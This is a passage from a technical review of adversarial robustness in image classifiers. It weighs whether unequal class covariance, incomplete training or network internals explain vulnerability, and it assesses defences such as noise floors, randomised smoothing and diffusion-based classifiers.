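Richardson and Weiss also used different attacks on different classifiers. For the networks, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. For the optimal classifier and the SVMs, they used their own faster attack, which steps along the gradient until it reaches the decision boundary but does not try to minimize the change. They repeated some of the experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack and got similar distances.

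The attack on the RBF SVMs seems to have sometimes failed altogether. With no limit on its size, a perfect attack could flip the classifier's decision on any image. Yet the accuracy of the RBF SVMs under such an attack was 8% to 26% on the symmetric faces. Part of this seems to come from images that the SVM had wrong and the attack flipped to the right class. For the networks and linear SVMs, accuracy under attack exactly equals the clean error, as one would expect if every decision flipped. Subtracting the clean error from the RBF SVMs' accuracy under attack leaves about 2% to 22% of the faces, depending on the attribute, that the attack did not flip.

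The formula for f suggests a reason. Far from all the stored images, every exponential is close to zero, so f is nearly flat and its gradient gives an attacker little guidance. The attack can also get stuck at a local minimum where f still has its original sign.

According to the paper's appendix, the reported averages cover all test images, which would include those that the attack failed to flip, about 6% on the smiling task and about 22% on the eyeglasses task. For these images, the length of the attack is not a distance to the boundary, so it can distort the average. The successful attacks may also have been longer than necessary, which would make the SVMs look more robust than they are.

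The test sets for the RBF SVMs may also have been small. All 24 of the SVMs' reported accuracies on the symmetric faces are even percentages, which suggests only 50 images per task, in which case a survival rate of 2% would be a single image.

The choice of kernel width also favoured the SVMs. Richardson and Weiss used the narrowest kernel that still gave high accuracy, but left most of the networks' settings at their defaults. They found that an RBF SVM with a wide kernel behaves much like the fragile linear SVM. Fawzi and colleagues had already seen the effect of width when classifying the digits 4 and 5. Reducing the squared width from 1 to 0.1 doubled the average distance to the boundary, from 0.16 to 0.32, and lowered the test error from 1.1% to 0.5%.

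A narrow kernel also suits the symmetric data unusually well. The nearest stored images largely determine the SVM's output, so it roughly picks the class with the nearer examples. This is almost the same as the optimal rule for these data, which picks the class with the nearer surface. The similarity may explain much of the SVM's success on the generated images.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) tests SVMs without relying on the same attack. It presents a tool that can prove that no change within a given size limit will alter an SVM's decision. On MNIST, the tool could prove this for a much higher share of images than a comparable tool could for neural networks. A proof does not depend on an attacker's skill, so this is good evidence that some RBF SVMs are robust to small changes. The comparison with networks is less certain, because a tool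 may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

In the most extensive comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested SVMs and related classifiers that also classify by a vote among stored images. On Fashion-MNIST and two collections of handwritten characters, these mostly lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the attack budget grew. To check for misleading gradients, they ran an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. It revealed a problem in one fast approximation, but not in the SVMs themselves. They too found that narrower kernels were more robust.

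Their results are less favourable to SVMs in other ways. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 40/255 reduced an RBF SVM's accuracy to 16.2%. A classifier with the same kind of kernel but a different training objective kept 73.4%, though such classifiers tended to be less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the kernel methods beat a simple fully connected network by up to 4 percentage points in four of five class pairs. But a small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel methods under Euclidean attacks, and better when the limit applied to each coordinate. By contrast, Richardson and Weiss had found a clear advantage for RBF SVMs on CIFAR-10.

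Yadav and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Wang's *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Yadav's group attributes robustness in Gaussian-kernel classifiers to proper tuning. Some, but not all, Gaussian-kernel SVMs are more robust than an ordinary network on simple images, but the advantage shrinks or disappears on harder ones.

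The exact robustness of the RBF SVMs has limited bearing on the covariance account, because the optimal classifier already shows that a robust boundary exists for the symmetric data. The SVMs add evidence that a standard learning method can find a reasonably good boundary from examples.

### Later tests with a known optimal classifier

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of Richardson and Weiss's experiments, though one would be valuable because image networks and attacks have both improved a great deal since 2021. Yadav and colleagues tested a much larger convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10, and found that it lost accuracy under attack faster than a small one did. But they used real images, for which the best possible boundary is unknown.

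The closest follow-up, *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, uses Richardson and Weiss's code to fit MFA models to the digits 0 and 6. It generated 5,000 new images, trained a network on 80% of them, and tested whether images altered to fool that network also fooled the optimal classifier. For one image of a 6 from a model with 10 factors, the attack fooled the optimal classifier only when the allowed change reached 11. With a single factor, the allowed change had to reach 22.6, close to the maximum of 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

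These distances are far larger than the average of 3.0 that Richardson and Weiss found for the same pair of digits. The models differ in detail, but the main reason is probably that the attacks targeted the network. A small change that fools the network may barely affect the evidence that the optimal classifier uses. The experiment therefore overstates the optimal classifier's robustness, and it does not report how robust the network was, so it cannot separate the effect of the data from that of learning.

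Other studies in which the optimal classifier is known leave out either unequal covariance or attacks. *SynBench* (2022) tests how well pretrained networks preserve robustness, using pairs of Gaussian classes for which the robust-optimal classifier is known. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that one simplified type of network can match the robust-optimal classifier after adversarial training. In both papers, the two classes share a covariance matrix, so the optimal boundary is flat.

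*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) generates data more flexibly by passing Gaussian samples through an invertible neural network. The network can produce complicated images without changing the lowest possible clean error. It can change the lowest possible robust error, however, because it stretches some distances and shrinks others. The distance between two Gaussian classes before the transformation is therefore not enough to work out how much an attacker would need to change the final image.

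## Do networks trained on real data fail for this reason?

No study has established that networks trained on real data are vulnerable because of differences in class covariance. Real image classes vary little enough in some directions for unequal covariance to matter, but the available measurements don't compare how much two classes vary in the same direction. Several experiments have made networks more or less vulnerable without changing the class covariances, so a difference in covariance cannot be the only cause.

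### How thin are real image classes?

The covariance account applies only if there is a direction in which one class hardly varies and another varies much more. Most measurements of real images give the number of dimensions the images locally occupy, rather than how much each class varies in a given direction.

Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of four CIFAR-10 classes from the distances between neighbouring images. They got 22 for aeroplanes, 26 for cars, 25 for ships and 29 for trucks, out of 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues used the same method and got 23 for trucks. The two estimates for trucks therefore differ by 6, nearly as much as the gap of 7 between the highest and lowest classes in the first study. Larger images also have a low intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates 26 to 43 for the whole of ImageNet,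 out of 150,528.

Dimension counts don't measure how much a class varies in its thin directions. Suppose two classes share a centre and have a variance of 1 in the same ten directions. In the other 3,062 directions, class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.001 and class 2 has 0.01. Their participation ratios are 10.0 and 10.6, so the classes are almost identical by this measure. Yet a Euclidean change of about 0.064 can make the optimal classifier misclassify a typical member of class 1. If both standard deviations were 0.01, these directions would provide no evidence about the class.

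It is unclear whether classes of real photographs are about equally thin. Rounding to 8 bits adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0011 to most pixels, whatever the picture shows, and camera noise may also be similar across classes. Both would make classes equally thin. But texture could make them unequal, because fur varies more from pixel to pixel than a clear sky does.

The smallest variances are hard to measure directly because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, and each image has 3,072 coordinates. Even if a class had the same variance in every direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix from 5,000 images would be only about 5% of the true variance.

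Variance along a single direction chosen in advance is much easier to measure, since 5,000 images are enough to estimate it to within about 2%. Researchers could therefore find the changes that fool a network on some images, then use other images to measure how much each class varies in those directions. If the covariance account is right, the attacked class should vary much less than the class the network switches to. They would have to make this comparison within groups of similar images, because a curved class can vary widely overall but little around each image.

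### What separated samples show

Classes in standard image collections seem to lie well apart in pixel space. *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues that found this. If training images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image resists every attack of size ε on those images. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on the training images.

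This doesn't determine where the Bayes-optimal boundary lies, because that depends on the densities in the gap between the samples. In the earlier example, the centres are 5 apart and the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.5. If we draw 5,000 points from each class, the closest points of the two classes will typically be about 3.1 apart, but the optimal boundary is only 0.10 from the centre of the compact class.

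A sample can also miss the members of a class that determine the boundary. In the one-dimensional example with a common centre and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, suppose the broad component supplies only one in 100,000 members of class 2 and the rest lie far away. A sample of 5,000 members of class 2 has a 95% chance of containing none of these rare members, but they keep the optimal boundary within 0.057 of the common centre.

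However, a network is trained only on samples. When the gap between classes is wide and nearly empty, many boundaries classify the training data perfectly, and placing the boundary next to the compact class improves accuracy by almost nothing. The boundary's position then depends mostly on how the network learns. Wide separation therefore makes class covariance a weaker explanation for the vulnerability of trained networks, even if the Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile.

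*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) also suggests that networks are less robust than the data allow. It modelled MNIST and ImageNet with generative networks and estimated the highest robustness that any classifier could reach on the modelled images. Robustly trained networks were far below this limit. The limit applies to the robust-optimal classifier, so the Bayes-optimal one could still be fragile. The estimate also depends on how well the generative models match real photographs.

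### Directions that the data do not use

If the choice of boundary depends on learning, a network may make errors in directions that contain no data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argued that such errors are a major source of vulnerability. A network can classify every point on a thin surface correctly and still misclassify many points just off it, and more directions lead off the surface when the surrounding space has more dimensions.

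Haldar and colleagues describe a theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) that gives one mechanism for adversarial vulnerability. The theorem assumes that all the data lie in a linear subspace. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part doesn't affect the network's output on the data, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an input off the subspace.

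This vulnerability depends on the starting weights, so small starting weights or a penalty on weight size should reduce it. Haldar and colleagues found that each helped only slightly in simulations, and they prove that a related weakness can remain after training has fully converged.

In their model, the data form several clusters, each of which varies in only d of the D dimensions. Each cluster also has its own small random shift in all D dimensions. A fully trained two-layer network uses these shifts as clues to the label, which gives it weights in directions where no cluster varies. An attacker can then imitate the shifts of the other class.

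As the number of unused dimensions, g = D − d, grows, their bound on the Euclidean size of this attack levels off, but their bound on the largest change to any coordinate goes to zero. If the shifts keep the same total length, the second bound falls roughly as √(log g / g). For 20-dimensional data, going from the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet image would reduce the second bound by a factor of about 6. In their simulations, unrestricted attacks pointed increasingly away from the data surface as D grew.

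The clusters can all be equally thin in the same directions, so this explanation doesn't require the classes to differ in covariance. The earlier experiment distinguishes the two explanations because grey borders made networks easier to fool without adding variance to either class.

Directions off the surface may not account for most attacks, though. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks nearly always left the surface, but they also found adversarial examples on it. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports that, on real datasets, attacks along the surface succeeded more often than attacks off it. The true surface is unknown for real images, so this comparison relies on approximations.

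### Slow learning along thin directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite two studies in which reducing the data to its main directions did not make networks robust. This suggests that unused directions are not the whole problem. They attribute the vulnerability to directions in which the data vary only a little but which the network needs to tell the classes apart.

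Their example is a classifier that distinguishes birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Beaks distinguish the two in these cases. A network quickly learns to use wing length but is slower to learn to use beaks, so if training stops early, it relies too little on beaks.

In the formal model, each class fills a box evenly. The boxes overlap in d wide coordinates and are disjoint in several thin ones. In each wide coordinate, class 1 runs from −k to l − k and class 2 from −(l − k) to k. Both classes have standard deviation σw in each wide coordinate and a smaller one, σt, in each thin coordinate, so their covariance matrices are identical.

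The overlap coefficient ν is the share of each class that lies where the boxes overlap in all the wide coordinates. For these boxes it is (2k/l)^d. The paper omits the factor of 2, but this doesn't affect its theorems, which use only ν.

The classifier is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability s that the input belongs to class 1. Gradient descent improves the weights by moving them repeatedly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is

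E[s(1 − s) xxᵀ]

where E is the average over all inputs. The matrix xxᵀ contains the products of each pair of coordinates, so the curvature is large along wide coordinates and small along thin ones.

Curvature limits the step size, because a step that is too long overshoots the minimum. A step of size α removes a fraction of about αh of the remaining error along a direction with curvature h. The wide coordinates limit α to about 1/σw². Each step then removes a roughly constant fraction of the error along the wide coordinates, but only about σt²/σw² of the error along the thin ones.

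Theorem 4.2 in the paper turns this into a number of steps. To bring the weights within δ of their best values takes on the order of

- log(1/δ) steps for the wide coordinates
- (σw/σt)² × log(1/δ) steps for the thin coordinates

If the wide coordinates vary 100 times as much as the thin ones, the second number is 10,000 times larger.

By Theorem 4.3, the loss falls quickly to a threshold on the order of ν ln 2, because the wide coordinates leave a share ν of the inputs undecided and a coin-flip guess has a loss of ln 2. Further progress depends on the thin coordinates. If ν is 1%, the threshold is around 0.007, so training can look finished long before the boundary has settled. If ν is zero, the wide coordinates are enough and convergence is fast. Both theorems also cover a two-layer linear network.

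A small example shows why an unfinished boundary can be fragile. Suppose class 1 runs from −0.4 to 0.6 in a wide coordinate x and class 2 from −0.6 to 0.4, while a thin coordinate t is 0.1 for class 1 and −0.1 for class 2. The boundary t = 0 is 0.1 from every point. The tilted boundary x + 4t = 0 also classifies essentially every point correctly, but it passes through an endpoint of each class. An attack of size 0.09 changes no decisions with the boundary t = 0 and 37% of them with the tilted one.

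The proof shows that the number of steps stated in the theorems is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. It also omits the effect of the class means on the average of xxᵀ, which depends on both the means and the variances. In the example, t has no variance within either class, so the theorem's number of steps is infinite, but the largest curvature at the start of training is only about 11 times the smallest. If the values of t were ±0.01, the ratio would be about 1,000, so learning can still be slow when the classes are close together in the thin direction.

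Slow learning causes fragility only if the thin direction separates the classes by more than the attacker can move an input. If the classes are closer together than that, longer training makes the network less robust. In the earlier two-feature example, a classifier that had learned only the wide feature would have a robust error of 18%, compared with almost 100% for the fully trained one.

### Experiments with longer training

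The two accounts predict different effects of better training. If the optimal boundary itself is fragile, getting closer to it should not make the network more robust. If the network has not finished learning, longer training should help, and so should second-order methods, which adjust the step to the curvature in each direction.

Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, without adversarial training. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes and clean accuracy hardly changed afterwards, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose much faster when they added KFAC, an approximate second-order method, to the standard optimiser Adam.

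| dataset | training | attack size per pixel | accuracy under attack | earlier result for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam and KFAC, 1,000 passes | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam and KFAC, 1,000 passes | 0.3 | about 40% | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam, 4,000 passes | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 result of 60% would be remarkable if it held up. It is higher than the 47% that the paper quotes for an adversarially trained network, and it matches one of the specially trained networks in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, which used scores from a much stronger set of attacks.

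The attacks on the long-trained networks were weak. Haldar and colleagues used a single method that follows the gradient of the loss in steps of 2/255, and it took only four steps on CIFAR-10. Very long training can also make a network so confident that this gradient almost vanishes, and an attack can then fail even when an adversarial example is nearby. The reported accuracies are therefore upper limits, and the true ones could be much lower.

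Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) repeat the main conclusion in the journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. If the gains hold up under stronger attacks, that will show that much of the usual vulnerability comes from incomplete training. Otherwise, the experiment provides little evidence for or against either account.

The gains disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, a common step that rescales their internal values during training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that such networks converge to a boundary that keeps all training points at similar margins, instead of one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Slow learning alone would therefore not explain the fragility of the many image networks that use batch normalisation.

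### Fragile boundaries after full training

A network can have a fragile boundary even after it finishes training, because training methods favor some solutions over others and can favor fragile ones. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Haldar and colleagues cite Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) and Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), who showed that gradient methods can lead two-layer networks to fragile solutions even when robust networks exist.

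The model of Frei and colleagues has k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other. A linear classifier can be fragile in this model. Suppose the centres are scaled to length 1, and the classifier's weight vector is the sum of the class 1 centres minus the sum of the class 2 centres. If the centres are exactly at right angles, the boundary is 1/√k from every centre. With 100 clusters, that distance is 0.1, although the halfway point between two centres is 0.71 from each. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving an input slightly towards all the centres of the other class and away from all those of its own class.

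The bound on the attack size for the trained networks depends on k in the same way. A rule that picks the nearest centre would avoid the problem, but ordinary training does not find that rule.

This weakness depends on the network's design. The networks in these theorems use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. According to Haldar and colleagues, Min and Vidal showed in 2024 that a polynomial version of these units can make networks robust to larger attacks. Min and Vidal also prove, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, that standard training can find a robust classifier when the clusters are round Gaussians with centres at right angles to each other.

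None of these results requires one class to be thinner than the other. In theory, they separate the effect of learning from the effect of class covariance, but only for simple data and shallow networks. Haldar and colleagues add that the attacks in Frei and colleagues' model are about as large as the differences between the clusters, so people could see them. The results therefore apply better to moderately large attacks than to invisible ones.

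### Causes inside the network

Other researchers look for the cause in a network's decision regions, internal features or weights. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the image until the network reached that confidence, and most samples still looked like noise. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class.

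They argue that such a large region comes close to every image, so any image is easy to move into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust network. Random images were also further from these smaller regions.

But a region with many dimensions can still be far from the data. In the earlier example of two round Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and means 10 apart, the optimal classifier is more than 90% confident everywhere more than 0.22 from its flat boundary, so both confident regions have the full number of dimensions. Yet a typical input is about 5 from the boundary. Robust training could also have caused both changes, which would explain the correlation across the 18 networks. The study did not compare the variances of different classes in the same direction, so it doesn't test the covariance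 account.

### Interference between features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Changing one feature then also changes the values the network reads out for others.

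Suppose a network represents five classes by five evenly spaced arrows of equal length in a plane, and that A, B and C are neighbours in that order. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for C raises the score of B relative to A by 0.11, whereas adding 0.1 to the evidence for B raises it by only 0.07. An attacker can therefore make the network classify an A as a B by adding evidence for C, even though A still has the most evidence and remains the true label.

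Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the correct class is always the one with the most evidence. When they compressed the network's representation into fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks closely matched the directions predicted from its weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave it one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Since the task was the same in both cases, the vulnerability came from the compression rather than the class covariances.

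Attacks transferred from one squeezed network to another in 5% of cases when the inputs were uncorrelated and in 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into similar arrangements. The covariance account can also explain transfer, since different networks might learn the same fragile boundary, but only the interference account predicts how an attack on one class will affect the network's scores for the other classes.

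For real images, this prediction worked best in networks with very few internal dimensions. In a vision transformer (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions, but clean accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong penalties on weight size raised the correlation again, even without a limit on dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They did not compare its effect with that of class covariance on real images.

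### Weights that stretch or suppress some directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to weights that are easy to compress because a few rows or singular values are much larger than the rest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. Take a 400 by 400 matrix whose squared entries add up to 1. If all its singular values are equal, it multiplies the length of every input by 0.05. If only one is nonzero, it multiplies the length of an input in that direction by 1, or 20 times as much. An attacker can use such a direction to turn a small change in the image into a large change inside the network.

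The researchers made networks more compressible in several ways, and accuracy under attack fell. In some experiments they held the overall size of the weights fixed, which rules out larger weights as the explanation. The effect also appeared in vision transformers and persisted under adversarial training. Because the training images stayed the same, these experiments show that changes in the weights can add vulnerability without any change in class covariance, but not how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from such changes.

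More compressible networks were also easier to fool with a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many images. Larger weights alone did not have this effect. Universal perturbations are also compatible with the covariance account. In the running example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, adding 0.06 to every member of the compact class moves more than 99% of them across the optimal boundary.

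*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* links vulnerability to directions at the opposite end of the scale, those that a layer almost erases. In three models that describe images in words, attacks tended to shift the input of some layers towards these directions, even when the attacks were not designed to do so. The paper suggests that information about the image is then lost as it passes through the network. The two models with more such layers were also more vulnerable to an attack designed to exploit them, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

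Unlike class covariances alone, this account predicts which internal directions an attack will favour. The experiments do not directly compare the two explanations, because the models produced free-form descriptions instead of choosing between two classes with measurable covariances.

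## What follows for defences, including classifiers built from a model of each class?

A defence should move a network closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier if the network is fragile because it learned a poor boundary, but if the data make the Bayes-optimal classifier itself fragile, the defence has to move it towards a different boundary. This distinction matters most for generative classifiers, which are designed to approximate the Bayes-optimal classifier directly.

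### Modelling each class

A generative classifier learns a separate probability distribution for the inputs of each class. It then assigns a new input to the class most likely to have produced it. An ordinary network learns only to tell the classes apart, and a few convenient features may be enough for that. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a generative classifier can't rely on those features alone, because it is trained to model the whole input. The paper is about changes in the data between training and use, not attacks.

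Modelling the whole input may prevent some failures of learning, but it can't remove fragility that comes from the data. A generative classifier that uses the true densities is the Bayes-optimal classifier, so Richardson and Weiss point out that even the true model can give an arbitrarily vulnerable classifier if the variances are very unequal. In the running example, where the classes share a centre and have standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, a perfect model of both classes puts the boundary 0.030 from that centre.

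A less accurate model can be more robust. For example, if it overestimated the compact class's standard deviation as 0.05, the boundary would be at 0.123, and robust error at a budget of 0.1 would be 10% instead of 55%.

### Analysis by synthesis

The best-known early attempt is "analysis by synthesis", which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built from one generative model per digit. Each model contains a network G that turns a short code z into an image. To classify an image x, the method searches each digit's codes for the one whose image matches x best. The score for digit c is

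−‖Gc(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − a penalty for unusual codes

and the digit with the highest score wins.

The method classified 99.0% of unattacked MNIST images correctly. The median Euclidean change that fooled it was 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary convolutional network and 1.4 for an adversarially trained one. Schott and colleagues also computed a lower bound on the change needed to fool the method on each image, and these bounds averaged 0.69.

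The advantage depended on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 77% for a version that first rounded every pixel to black or white and 88% for the adversarially trained network. The method also scaled badly, reaching only 54% clean accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10.

The score uses the same σ for every digit, so the model gives all digits equal noise in the directions off their surfaces. This is the safe case in Richardson and Weiss's Theorem 2, and the same argument about distances applies. Let r be the distance from x to its best match in its own class, and d the distance from x to the nearest image that any other class's network can produce. If we ignore the penalty, no change to x shorter than (d − r)/2 can flip the decision.

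Some of the robustness may therefore come from assuming the same noise level for every class, rather than from modelling each class. Fitting a separate σ to each digit might describe the data better, but it could make the boundary fragile again.

### Putting a floor under the variance

A defender can impose nearly equal noise by adding it. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to both classes and build the optimal classifier for the noisy versions. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variances become σ1² + s² and σ2² + s². No class can now have a variance below s² in any direction. With the new variances, the boundary formula for two classes with a common centre becomes

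b² = ln[(σ2² + s²)/(σ1² + s²)] / [1/(σ1² + s²) − 1/(σ2² + s²)]

In the running example with s = 0.1, the variances are 0.0101 and 1.01, a ratio of exactly 100, and b rises from 0.030 to 0.217. Even if σ1 were zero, b would be 0.216, so the boundary no longer collapses onto the compact class as that class gets thinner.

If this boundary is used on the original inputs, without added noise, the compact class is safe against a budget of 0.1, because only points more than 11 standard deviations from its centre are within reach of the boundary. The errors come from the spread-out class. About 17% of it lies within 0.217 of the centre and about 25% within 0.317, so the clean error averaged over the two classes is 8.6% and the robust error is 12.4%.

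The lowest robust error any classifier can reach at this budget is 9.2%. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| added noise s | boundary | clean error | robust error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 1.3% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 14% | 18% |

Too little noise makes matters slightly worse, because the boundary moves into the spread-out class without leaving the compact class enough room. The best amount here is about 0.053, roughly half the attacker's budget, which puts the boundary almost exactly where the robust-optimal classifier puts it.

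Noise also helps when the classes share a covariance matrix. In the earlier two-feature example, the narrow feature had means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts its weight from 500 times that of the wide feature to 5 times. Robust error at a budget of 0.1 falls from almost 100% to 23%, but clean error rises to 11%. Robust training had a similar effect on this example.

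When there are many thin directions, the same noise can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose the compact class has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,072 directions, and the spread-out class has a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the Euclidean change needed to fool the classifier on a typical compact input from 1.1 to 11.5, and the change per coordinate from 0.022 to 0.21. Clean error stays negligible because almost no inputs from the spread-out class fall near the new boundary. Results may be worse for real photographs, since both classes may be thin in most of those directions.

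### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise when the classifier is running. It makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, no Euclidean change shorter than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability function Φ. As *DiffSmooth* (2023) explains, such a certificate holds for every possible attack, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

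The vote works only if the underlying classifier classifies noisy inputs correctly. In the running example with s = 0.1, only 24% of noisy copies of an input at the common centre fall within the original boundary of ±0.030, so the vote there goes to class 2. It also goes to class 2 everywhere else, so the smoothed classifier never picks the compact class.

If the underlying classifier is instead the optimal one for the noisy densities, 97% of the copies fall within its boundary of ±0.217. The certificate at the centre is 0.188, and the vote changes at almost exactly 0.217. Smoothing gives nearly the same boundary as the variance floor, and its guarantee doesn't require knowing the class covariances, although they still affect how accurate the smoothed classifier can be.

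### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one as a classifier. The method adds noise of many strengths to an image and has the network predict that noise once for each class label. The classifier picks the label with the smallest weighted prediction error. The errors approximate each class's log-density at the image.

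How much the classifier relies on fine detail depends on the noise levels it uses. Take a class that follows a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If we add noise of size s to an input x, the best possible denoiser recovers x with an average squared error of

(σ⁴s² + s⁴x²) / (σ² + s²)²

Weighting this error by 1/s³ and integrating over all noise levels gives x²/(2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant that is the same for every class. This is the exact negative log-density up to a constant, so a perfect diffusion classifier with these weights has the fragile boundary at 0.030. If the integral starts at s = 0.1 instead of zero, the boundary moves out to 0.192, so leaving out the low noise levels acts as another kind of variance floor.

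Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with SBGC, an earlier generative classifier that computes the model's log-likelihood by integration, and with an adversarially trained network:

| classifier | clean accuracy | accuracy, 8/255 per coordinate | accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
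| robust diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

SBGC's complete failure shows that modelling each class isn't enough for robustness. The covariance account predicts this failure if real classes have very unequal small variances, but errors in the learned densities could also cause it. Chen and colleagues also found that using only the lowest noise levels reduced the plain classifier's robustness. That would fit the calculation above, except that robustness also fell when they used fewer levels spread evenly over the whole range.

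An "optimal" diffusion model has a reported accuracy of 100% under attack, but it is optimal for a finite set of images that includes the test images. Its density for each class consists of that class's known examples, blurred by the same noise in every class. Classifying with it therefore resembles applying a nearest-neighbour rule to well-separated samples, and its success doesn't mean that the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs is robust.

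The robust version in the table first changes the image by up to 8/255 per coordinate to make it more likely under the model, regardless of class. In the running example, an ideal version of this step with a limit of 0.1 would move every input 0.1 towards the common centre, where the total density is highest. Inputs up to 0.130 from the centre would then end up inside the original boundary. The resulting classifier is almost exactly the robust-optimal one for a budget of 0.1, although the step uses no information about either class's variance.

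### How good are diffusion classifiers now?

The robust diffusion classifier's lead of 4.8 percentage points comes from a small test, in which sampling error alone is about 2 points. A network trained specifically against Euclidean attacks also did better than the classifier against those attacks, at 84.8%. Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients for their attack only when the classifier took a single step to raise the likelihood, because more steps needed too much memory. In that setting, the exact attack was hardly stronger than the approximate one they used elsewhere.

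Randomness also complicates the evaluation. With the likelihood step in front of an ordinary network, accuracy under attack was 71.7% if each step used one random noise level but only 2.3% if it averaged over all levels. With the diffusion classifier behind the averaged version, accuracy was still 73.2%, so the diffusion classifier's result doesn't depend on the random choice of levels.

Later work found similar weaknesses in a related approach, in which an ordinary classifier uses a diffusion model's internal features. One such classifier in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) had 82% clean accuracy but only 5% under a 20-step gradient attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a similar method relied heavily on randomness at prediction time and lost much of its accuracy when the attack averaged over that randomness. The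 paper also says that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training, and it uses diffusion models to improve that training rather than replace it.

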